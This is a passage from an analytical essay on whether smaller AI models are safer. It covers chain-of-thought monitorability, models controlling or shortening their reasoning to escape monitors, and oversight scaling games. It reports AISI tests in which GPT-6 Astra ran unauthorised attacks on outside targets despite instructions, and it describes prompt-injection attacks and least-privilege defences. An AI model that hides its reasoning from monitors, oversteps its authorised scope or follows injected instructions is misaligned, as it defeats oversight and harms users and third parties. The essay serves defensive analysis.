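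They compared the models at equal scores, because otherwise a difference in monitorability might reflect how able the models were instead of how large. A small model that reasons at length can solve as many problems as a large one that reasons briefly, and they could then test which of the two a monitor can follow better. The models' scores rarely matched exactly, so the researchers drew straight lines between the measured points to estimate the values in between.

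They found that a deployer who planned to use a large model at low effort could generally use a smaller one at higher effort instead, with comparable ability and better monitorability. The price of doing this is the monitorability tax. OpenAI uses the term for extra inference compute in one place and for a small loss of ability in another, and an invented example shows how both can be right:

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Large model, longer reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
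|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Total compute | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Problems solved | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| g-mean² | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The small model solves as many problems as the large model does when reasoning briefly, but it uses twice the compute. If the company is willing to use 20,000 units of compute anyway, the small model solves three percentage points fewer problems than the large model would by reasoning for longer.

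This result supports the safety reason for choosing a small model but works against the money and energy reasons, because the arrangement that is easier to monitor uses more compute. The benefit also depends on the small model reasoning at length, so a company that cuts the reasoning short to save money may lose it. OpenAI didn't consider waiting time, and 20,000 tokens can take a long time to write.

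If the company that sorts support emails uses a model that outputs only a label, a smaller model is no easier to monitor, because a monitor sees only the email and the label whatever the model's size. Monitorability matters more for the agent that issues refunds, where a monitor might notice from the agent's reasoning that it misread the policy.

A deployer may also be able to avoid the tax. OpenAI asked models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and showed the monitor the new chain of thought. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and it is needed only in cases that call for a closer look. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a company could let a large model reason briefly most of the time and question it when something looks wrong.

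OpenAI acknowledges some weaknesses in the size comparison. It trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of the differences, including the "medium" model's large departure from the trend in monitorability. The tests of ability covered the same subjects as the training, so the trade-off may be different on unfamiliar work. The range of sizes was also probably narrower than it sounds. If parameters and training data grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a hundredfold increase in training compute means only about ten times as many parameters, roughly an increase from 8 billion to 70 billion.

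### Training matters as well as size

If small models are easier to monitor because they are less able, monitorability should fall as a model improves. Xiong and colleagues measured ability and monitorability in two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, as they went through reinforcement learning. The correlation was weak and inconsistent. In the smaller model, ability and monitorability rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In the larger model, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in coding.

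The training data made a clearer difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average g-mean² peaked at 0.42 after training on mathematics, code and science, and at 0.57 when the researchers added an instruction-following stage after similar training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the peaks were 0.54 and 0.64. Two models of the same size can therefore differ a lot in how easy they are to monitor.

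The larger of the two models had the higher peak in all four training mixtures that Xiong and colleagues compared, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts. This is weak evidence about size, because the models came from different families and the researchers didn't match them for ability. OpenAI's experiment is better designed to test the effect of size. But someone choosing between finished models is in much the same position as Xiong and colleagues, because the candidates differ in size, ability and training.

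Both models were also harder to monitor on harder tasks, such as larger logic puzzles. Xiong and colleagues suspect that when a model can't reliably work out an answer, it may rely on a hint without making this clear in its reasoning. This is a problem for the smallest-sufficient rule, because the smallest model that passes is closer to its limit than a larger one, so more of the job is hard for it. But difficulty can also make monitoring easier. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues showing that monitorability is higher on tasks that need several steps of computation. Perhaps a model is easiest to monitor when it is small enough that it has to write out its steps but large enough to reach the answer by following them.

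Longer reasoning isn't always clearer. When Xiong and colleagues let the 1.5-billion model write up to 8,192 tokens during training instead of 4,096, its average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although it became slightly better at the tasks. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI varied the length of reasoning in finished models. The two results do show that a long chain of thought can contain a lot of text that is no use to a monitor.

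A high score can also be misleading. The models that scored better based their answers more on the prompt and less on their written reasoning. Many of the tests place a hint in the prompt, so a model could mention the hint and score well even if its reasoning had little effect on its answer. To check this, Xiong and colleagues changed the end of the written reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed. The results agreed with g-mean² on most tasks for the 4-billion-parameter model, but less consistently for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

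### Control over the chain of thought

A monitor that reads the chain of thought could also fail if the model controls what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, calls the ability to do this controllability. Researchers can't easily test it under every realistic incentive to evade a monitor, so they tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning. They added an instruction, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word, to each of over 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply.

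The frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. In two families of open-weight models, larger models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, though the difference shrank at the largest sizes. Controllability fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning, which cut one model's score by more than a factor of ten. These results favour a small model that reasons at length, which also did well in the monitorability experiment.

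But writing in lowercase is different from leaving out something a monitor needs. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that some of the low scores came from the models' usual opening words. Two models with 32 billion parameters began almost every chain of thought with "Okay", which often broke the instruction at the first word. When the researchers excluded the usual opening words, average compliance rose from 8 to 25 per cent in one model and from 3 to 23 per cent in the other. A low score may therefore understate how much control a model could have later in its reasoning.

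Van Deventer and colleagues also compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that neither consistently fell as the other rose. On a set of physics problems, models better at adding something to their reasoning or changing its style were easier to monitor (correlations between 0.29 and 0.74), while models better at leaving things out were harder to monitor (correlations of −0.37 and −0.55). Leaving things out seems closer to what a deployer would worry about, but other tests gave different patterns, and 12 models are too few to establish any pattern. The finding that larger models have more control over their reasoning is therefore only a modest reason to expect them to be harder to monitor.

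Controllability can also change faster between generations of models than between sizes. In September, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the new flagship was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at controlling its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models complied with instructions about their chains of thought, counting only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens because longer ones are harder to control. Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent, so the reassuring scores from March no longer describe the best models.

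Monitorability fell mostly because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or almost empty, so they left out evidence that the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought, although Astra remained harder to monitor in two environments. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which a model that can do more without writing leaves the monitor less to read. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

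Astra differs from Sol in more ways than size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times, adding computation per token without adding parameters. According to Fortune, several safety experts weren't necessarily worried that looping made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. A model could then have few parameters and still do much of its reasoning out of sight, so parameter count would be the wrong measure of size for a deployer who wanted a model that was easy to monitor.

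A model that is harder to monitor may also misbehave less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. To take invented rates, if Sol misbehaved in 1 per cent of tasks and monitors caught 80 per cent of those cases, while Astra misbehaved in 0.5 per cent and monitors caught 60 per cent, misconduct would go unnoticed in 0.2 per cent of tasks for each model. The real comparison is harder because a model can receive fewer flags either because it behaves better or because monitors miss more. OpenAI's view that Astra is better aligned is also based on other evaluations.

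### The gap between overseer and overseen

Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, so a deployer can improve it by changing either one. OpenAI had many monitors watch the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, and found that larger and more capable monitors generally did better. Monitors also did better when they reasoned more. In tests on o4-mini, the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read o4-mini's chain of thought.

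Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had language models play games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to prevent this, and rated each model in each role using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

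p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the two sides have equal ratings in the game, each wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues distinguished skill at a game from general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that as general ability increases, skill stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. The slope of the line differed between games and between the two roles.

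| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help other players identify a secret opponent | Both sides improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden functions in a program | Both sides improve, the opponent faster | 10.0% |
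| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a simulated crisis | The overseer improves, the opponent hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are estimates from the fitted lines, not counts of games won. They also assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed. The estimated success generally falls further as the gap widens.

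The slopes show whether a smaller model or a better monitor would help more. Between the flat parts of the curves, let g_G and g_H be the general ratings of the overseer and its opponent, and m_G and m_H the slopes for the two roles. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (ln 10 / 400) × (constant + m_G·g_G − m_H·g_H)

Raising the overseer's general rating by one point helps in proportion to m_G, and lowering the opponent's by one point helps in proportion to m_H. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, m_G was larger, so improving the overseer by a point helped more than weakening the opponent by a point. In Debate and Wargames, a weaker opponent would have helped very little. Weakening the opponent was better only in Backdoor Code. Even there, more capable models produced working programs more often but weren't better at getting a working program past the auditor.

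These games are very different from monitoring a model that handles refunds. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, whereas most of the errors a company has to catch are ordinary mistakes. Engels and colleagues also describe their settings as simplified. The results can't be used to estimate how often a real monitor would fail, but that rate probably still depends on the abilities of both the monitor and the model being monitored.

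Choosing smaller models therefore does not necessarily narrow the gap between an agent and its monitor. Suppose a company's agent has a rating of 1,500 in some oversight game and its monitor has 1,400. By the Elo formula, the monitor wins 36 per cent of the time. Replacing the agent with a smaller one rated 1,300 raises this to 64 per cent. If the company also replaces the monitor with a smaller one rated 1,200, the figure falls back to 36 per cent. The company could also reach 64 per cent by keeping the original agent and using a monitor rated 1,600. For the most capable agents, a stronger monitor may not exist, and then using a less capable agent is the only way to put the monitor ahead.

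A strong monitor can use more compute than a small agent saves. An agent with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token, and a monitor with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 billion for each token it reads. If the monitor reads everything, the total is about 156 billion per token, more than the 70-billion model would use to do the job unmonitored with the same number of tokens. Having the monitor read one output in ten lowers the average to about 30 billion but leaves most outputs unread. Monitoring frontier models also takes substantial compute. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use by outside customers has a "significant compute cost".

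### Mistakes that overseers share or accept

Even a capable monitor misses an error if it would have made the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

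Suppose a monitor checks refund decisions by working out each one itself and flagging any disagreement. If it repeats half of the agent's mistakes, it can catch at most the other half, however accurate it is on other cases. Using a smaller agent doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. If a company distils its agent from a large model and then uses that large model as the monitor, it has trained the agent to imitate the monitor, and the agent may well have learned the same mistakes. A monitor from another developer may be a better choice even if it is slightly less capable. The company can check by counting how many of the agent's known errors each monitor repeats.

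The case for a smaller model is stronger in one way when the reviewers are human, because people don't become less able when the company buys a cheaper model. There is also evidence that the errors of larger models can be harder for people to deal with. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer versions of several model families, up to GPT-4. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers but declined fewer questions. Later models often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier one would have avoided answering, and people checking the answers frequently accepted wrong ones as correct.

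Those models are all old now and predate models that reason at length before answering, so the result is more useful as a warning than as a description of current models. It also concerns how people handle errors, not how many errors there are in total. In the refund example, if staff review every decision and catch 80 per cent of the small model's errors, the small model is cheaper only if they catch fewer than about 29 per cent of the large model's. A company can test whether the difference is close to that big by giving its reviewers a mix of correct decisions and real errors from both models, without telling them which model made each decision.

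## Whether smaller models do less harm

People who recommend small models for safety also assume that a smaller model can do less harm. Smaller models are usually less able, which limits the harm they could do if someone misuses them or they pursue something nobody asked for. But being less able also tends to make them fail more often, and they can do harm when they get something wrong or someone tricks them.

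The refund example shows how to weigh one kind of harm against the other. Without review, errors in 10,000 decisions a month cost $40,000 with the small model and $15,000 with the large one. Let q be the chance in a given month that the large model does some damage that the small one isn't able to do, and C the cost of that damage. The small model does less harm overall only if

q·C > $25,000

If q is one in a thousand, C has to be more than $25 million. An agent that can refund a few hundred dollars at a time is unlikely to do that much damage, so this company should worry more about errors. C could be far higher for a developer deciding whether to release a model that can break into corporate networks.

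The company's choice also has little effect on what criminals can do elsewhere. If it switches to a small model, nobody can misuse the large one through its website, but anyone can still download an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one.

### Harm from ability

Some of the clearest evidence on how a model's ability affects the harm it can do comes from tests of hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

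AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model released around the same time as Opus 4.5. AISI treats this simulation as weaker evidence, partly because a model can get stuck through poor long-term planning as well as a lack of hacking skill.

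Open-weight models can be very large, so the estimate shows how quickly dangerous abilities spread, not how they vary with size. It does show that a cheap model can have them. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Small models may also catch up over time. If the densing law applied to hacking, a model could match one four times its size from seven months earlier, but Xiao and colleagues did not test it on such tasks.

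AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump that closed models made in April 2026. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that open-weight models hadn't yet done so. According to The Decoder, the open-weight Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

Less able models can be incapable of some kinds of harm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successor's median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the ability became cheaper within a few months.

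These results don't show that the models could do the same to any real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use.

The harm a model can do also depends on who can use its abilities. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, block dangerous requests and ban users. AISI points out that a developer can't impose these measures on everyone once the model's parameters are public, and that people who have the parameters can often easily undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A malicious user may therefore be able to do more harm with a small open-weight model than with a more capable closed model that has effective safeguards.

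### Why the Astra and Sol tests don't isolate size

A model can also use its abilities in ways its operator did not authorise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI simulations with safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

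This doesn't show that larger models are more likely to overstep. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model, and it trained them differently. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes changes intended to improve alignment at many stages of training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Even if Astra is larger, the difference could come from any of these changes.

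OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their intended scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for citing this result but leaving out independent findings that made Astra look worse.

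The tests may disagree partly because they count different things. AISI's figures are for completed attacks, so they depend on a model's ability as well as on how often it tries. If two models both tried in 30 per cent of runs, and one succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and the other in almost all, they would score about 6 and 29 per cent. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised activity more often. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

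Researchers could isolate the effect of size by training models of different sizes in the same way, as OpenAI did in its study of monitorability, and then giving them all the same scope test.

### Manipulation and false statements

For most companies, harm by failure is the more immediate problem. It includes ordinary mistakes and cases where someone manipulates the model. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's.

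More able models may be better at recognising prompt injections. OpenAI states in its safety overview that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic office work. Because the two models were trained differently, these improvements cannot be attributed to size.

Training can make a model easier to manipulate without changing its size. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes models trained to reject injected instructions. One rejected over 90 per cent of the attacks on a standard benchmark. But when it had a tool for deleting user accounts, it obeyed 78 per cent of the attacks that lacked the wording it had learned to associate with danger. The paper gives an example of such an attack that the model had refused before this training. Models with such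 training also failed at the first step of 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the original model. A company that chose a model by size and benchmark score would have missed both problems.

Greater ability also does not ensure that a model uses only the access it needs. Li and Zhao cite tests, with no attacker involved, in which even the strongest model chose the wrong skill for more than a third of requests, and agents stayed within the access they needed throughout for fewer than 15 per cent. Li and Zhao blame the design of the tools. A tool with narrow access may require the model to specify a folder or an account, while one with broad access requires few details or none and so is easier to use.

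For false statements, the effect of size depends on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses on a share g of the rest, and all its guesses are wrong, the share of false answers is

(1 − k)·g

A small model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses on 20 per cent of the rest gives false answers 8 per cent of the time. A large model that knows 80 per cent but guesses on 90 per cent of the rest gives false answers 18 per cent of the time. Li's tests of factual recall suggest that larger models know more answers. The *Nature* study of older models found that larger and more heavily trained ones declined fewer questions, which suggests that larger models can also guess more often when they don't know the answer.

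Developers can reduce false statements without moving customers to a bigger class of model. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol made factual errors 7.7 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, compared with 11.4 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI used deliberately difficult prompts, so neither figure is typical of everyday use. A deployer choosing between models should count wrong answers and refusals to answer separately, because a single accuracy score does not distinguish them.

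### Compression and safety training

Dutta et al. and Qamar et al. found that compressing a model can change its answers while leaving its accuracy almost the same. They used questions with right and wrong answers, so they did not test whether compression also weakens safety training. But their results are a reason not to assume that a compressed model refuses the same harmful requests as the original.

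A small drop in a model's refusal rate can greatly increase harm. Suppose the original model complies with 5 of 500 harmful requests and the compressed version complies with 15. The refusal rate has fallen only from 99 to 97 per cent, but the number of harmful answers has tripled. A benchmark of ordinary questions wouldn't detect this.

The company can compare the two versions request by request with McNemar's method. If the compressed version complies with 12 requests that the original refused and refuses 2 that the original complied with, a result this lopsided would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so a test of this size can detect the change. The company should also check harmless requests, because a compressed model that refuses more of everything may look safer while being less useful.

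### The cheaper model that OpenAI released

In September 2026, OpenAI released a cheaper model just after it had shelved a more powerful one. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* reports that the company abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently ignored instructions. The next day it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which, as Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, notes, became the first 6.1 model to reach the public. (The name Sol belonged to OpenAI's flagship in the 5.6 generation, but Sol now ranks below Astra.)

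OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises performance close to that of the older GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while Astra costs $10 and $50. According to Business Today, Sol matched Astra on one coding test and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on a test of computer use. On scientific tasks, Astra got the highest score but cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol at its highest reasoning effort. If price is used in place of size, the rule of choosing the smallest sufficient model would favour Sol for any task it does well enough.

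The release may be an example of choosing a smaller model for safety, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many parameters either 6.1 model has. Its stated reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's behaviour, not its size. Business Today reports that GPT-6.1 Sol improved at following safety restrictions and made no attempts to bypass an automated safety review. Sol may have behaved better because it was less able, because OpenAI trained it differently or because the tests didn't bring out the same problems.

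OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra and later released a more capable version, GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the new version went on public sale in November, with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests than the version AISI had tested. OpenAI was therefore willing to release a more capable model once it considered the model's behaviour and safeguards acceptable.

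### A weak model that can pay and a strong one that can read

The harm an agent can do also depends on what the surrounding system allows it to do (its authority) and how much it can do without a person's approval (its autonomy).

Imagine that the refund company receives 100 fraudulent emails a month. A weak model falls for 20 of them and a strong one for 2. If every successful fraud takes the most the agent is allowed to pay, the monthly losses are:

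| | Can pay up to $5,000 | Can pay up to $50 | Can only read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $100,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Strong model | $10,000 | $100 | $0 |

The weak model with the $5,000 limit is by far the biggest risk to the company's money, and the strong model that can only read is among the safest. Switching to the strong model cuts losses tenfold, and lowering the limit cuts them a hundredfold. The company could also reduce the agent's autonomy by having a person approve every payment above $50.

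Li and Zhao make a similar point about agents in general. An offensive text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a developer can train a model not to write it. But an instruction to delete an account may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the user authorised, and the instruction alone doesn't show that. They conclude that software outside the model should check every action against the permissions the user has granted. They also claim that training can't solve the problem, but their evidence doesn't fully support this, since a developer could also tell the model what the user has authorised. Still, a check outside the model works even when the model misjudges the situation.

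Read-only access can still cause harm. A model that reads customers' records may reveal them in a reply, or mislead an employee who can make payments. A very capable model may also get around the restriction. In AISI's hardened network, the Astra models started with a network connection but no account in the company's system, and gained administrator control. The best safety argument for a less capable model is that the company can rely more on its restrictions if the model can't get around them, provided the company's tests haven't missed that ability.

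### Limiting tools at each step

A company can also reduce an agent's authority while the agent is working. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, June 2026) proposes showing an agent only the tools it needs for its next step, and withholding risky ones until the system has evidence that the user authorised them. For example, an agent summarising an email never sees the tool for sending email, and an agent replying to one sees that tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

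Each tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. The system looks for a sequence of steps that reaches the goal with the lowest score

(number of steps) + λ × (total risk)

where a low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk one 1 and a high-risk one 4. The parameter λ determines how long a detour the system will accept to avoid risk. A one-step shortcut using a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, and a four-step route using only low-risk tools scores 4. With λ at 2, the system takes the longer route. With λ at 0.5, it prefers the shortcut, but if the user hasn't authorised the tool, the system withholds it and the agent gets stuck.

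Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. To test the worst case, they used a program that carried out every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible.

| Tools the agent can see | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 100% |
| Ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| All that could run now | 1.51 | 75% |
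| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those needed and authorised (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every harmless task under all five arrangements. With λ at 0.5, the proposed method still blocked every injection, but the agent completed only 89 per cent of the tasks.

The zero follows almost directly from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the system withholds. Iyer and Babu then repeated the last two arrangements with seven real models, which they describe as spanning a roughly 30-fold range of scale. Every model made the risky call in 25 per cent of attacks without the authorisation check and in none with it. The 25 per cent is the share of tasks in which the risky tool was visible, and the setup forced most models to choose a tool, so the result doesn't show that small models resist manipulation as well as large ones. It does show that the check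 can work equally well for models of different sizes. With the check, each task used about 17 per cent more tokens.

The protection fails if the authorisation isn't genuine, for example if an attacker's email can mark its own recipient as confirmed. In the benchmark, reading a file establishes approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu specify that the approval comes from verified data or an explicit user action, not from the file's text, but a company would have to build that check itself. The method also can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is authorised to use, such as by paying the wrong amount.

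### Limiting what the model can compute

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege inside the model by restricting how much of its network it can use for each request. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper as a poster in 2026.

A language model's layers multiply its activations by large grids of parameters called matrices. Rauba and colleagues rewrite selected matrices as a sum of simpler parts in a fixed order and use only the first g of them:

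W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. Lowering g removes some of the computations the model can perform, and raising g restores them. To make the model work at different settings, the researchers train it at the highest g and a randomly chosen lower one at every step. The system then sets g for each request to keep the average g as low as possible while average performance stays above a target. This applies the smallest-sufficient rule to each request, with g in place of model size.

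In a 1-billion-parameter model that checked whether brackets matched, lowering g reduced accuracy much more on hard examples than on easy ones. Starting with a low g and raising it when the model was uncertain reached accuracy targets of 80 to 95 per cent with a lower average g than a fixed setting, though this sometimes meant running the model several times. In a half-billion-parameter model, some settings reduced performance in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, while largely preserving it in other subjects.

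The results come from small models and mostly harmless tasks, so they don't show that the method could remove a dangerous ability from a leading model. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that clever prompts or further training might recover abilities the method suppresses. Raising g when the model is uncertain could also make it more capable just when a malicious user makes a difficult, dangerous request. The system would need an upper limit on g based on who is asking and why, which their framework allows. The method also doesn't necessarily save memory, since all the parameters have to stay available.

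### Limiting what agents can do together

Agents with limited permissions can still do a lot of harm in combination. Suppose one agent reads customers' emails and writes case notes, and a second reads the notes and issues refunds. The first agent can't issue refunds, but a fraudulent email could influence its notes and so lead the second agent to issue one.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, published in July, proposes a way to find such combinations. It arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources. The distance between two actions on different resources is

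d = F × 2^(−(2D + 1))

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. Actions in distant parts of the company have a larger d, so an agent that can perform both has a wider reach.

The method then draws a link from one agent to another if they can communicate directly, or if one can write something the other reads, and the distances between their actions reach a chosen threshold. A system satisfies least autonomy under three conditions:

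- No agent's reach, including the actions of agents it can influence, exceeds a set limit.
- The company has explicitly allowed every link.
- No agents can combine their permissions in a forbidden way, for example by one approving access for another that it influences.

In Parisel's worked example, the limit on reach is 0.5. One agent handles audit evidence and legal documents, which belong to different divisions, and its reach of 0.875 exceeds the limit on its own. Another agent can write wire transfers and signing authorisations, and it influences an agent that reads software release records. Each of these two has a reach of only about 0.22, so both would pass a review of individual reach, but the method flags the pair because the authorisations one writes can open access for the other.

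Parisel hasn't tested the method on a real company, and the results depend on how well a company describes its resources and rules. The distance also doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. The labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss, which is the refund company's main concern.

Model size doesn't appear in the calculation. Replacing every large model with a small one wouldn't change each agent's reach, even if the small models were easier to trick. It could even make the system harder to control if the company followed Belcak and colleagues' advice and split one agent's work among specialised small models. If each model became a separate agent with its own permissions, the company would have 90 possible directions of influence to check among ten agents, compared with none for a single agent.

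## How capability is underestimated

A test shows only what a model did with a particular prompt, set of tools and limit on computation. The same model may do much more under other conditions, which weakens the last premise behind the smallest-sufficient rule, that tests show what a model can do. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation, and testers who do it badly underestimate the model.

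The company with the support emails can make three mistakes in this way, and different people pay for them.

| What the company misses | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A small model would have been good enough with better prompts or tools | The company rejects an 8-billion-parameter model and buys one with 70 billion | The company, which pays for the larger model, and anyone affected by the extra energy use |
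| The chosen model has abilities outside its task | The model that sorts emails can also write convincing fraudulent ones | The people who receive them, and the company only if someone holds it responsible |
| The chosen model gains abilities after deployment | Someone gives it new tools, fine-tunes it or lets it use more compute | Again mostly outsiders, at a time when the company has stopped testing |

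Rejecting a suitable small model often costs little. In the refund example, the large model costs 1.8 cents more per decision, or $180 a month for 10,000 decisions. If making the small model good enough took $4,000 of a developer's time, the company would need 22 months to recover the money, or about a week if it made a million decisions a month. The company can do this calculation itself and has a reason to, but it has much less reason to look for a model's abilities that would harm only people outside the company.

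### One model, two harnesses

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that manages its tools, memory and attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports an extreme case. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off.

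| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better results also cost less. A buyer who required 90 per cent and looked only at the Standard results would have rejected Astra, even though it could meet that requirement in the Provider Adapter.

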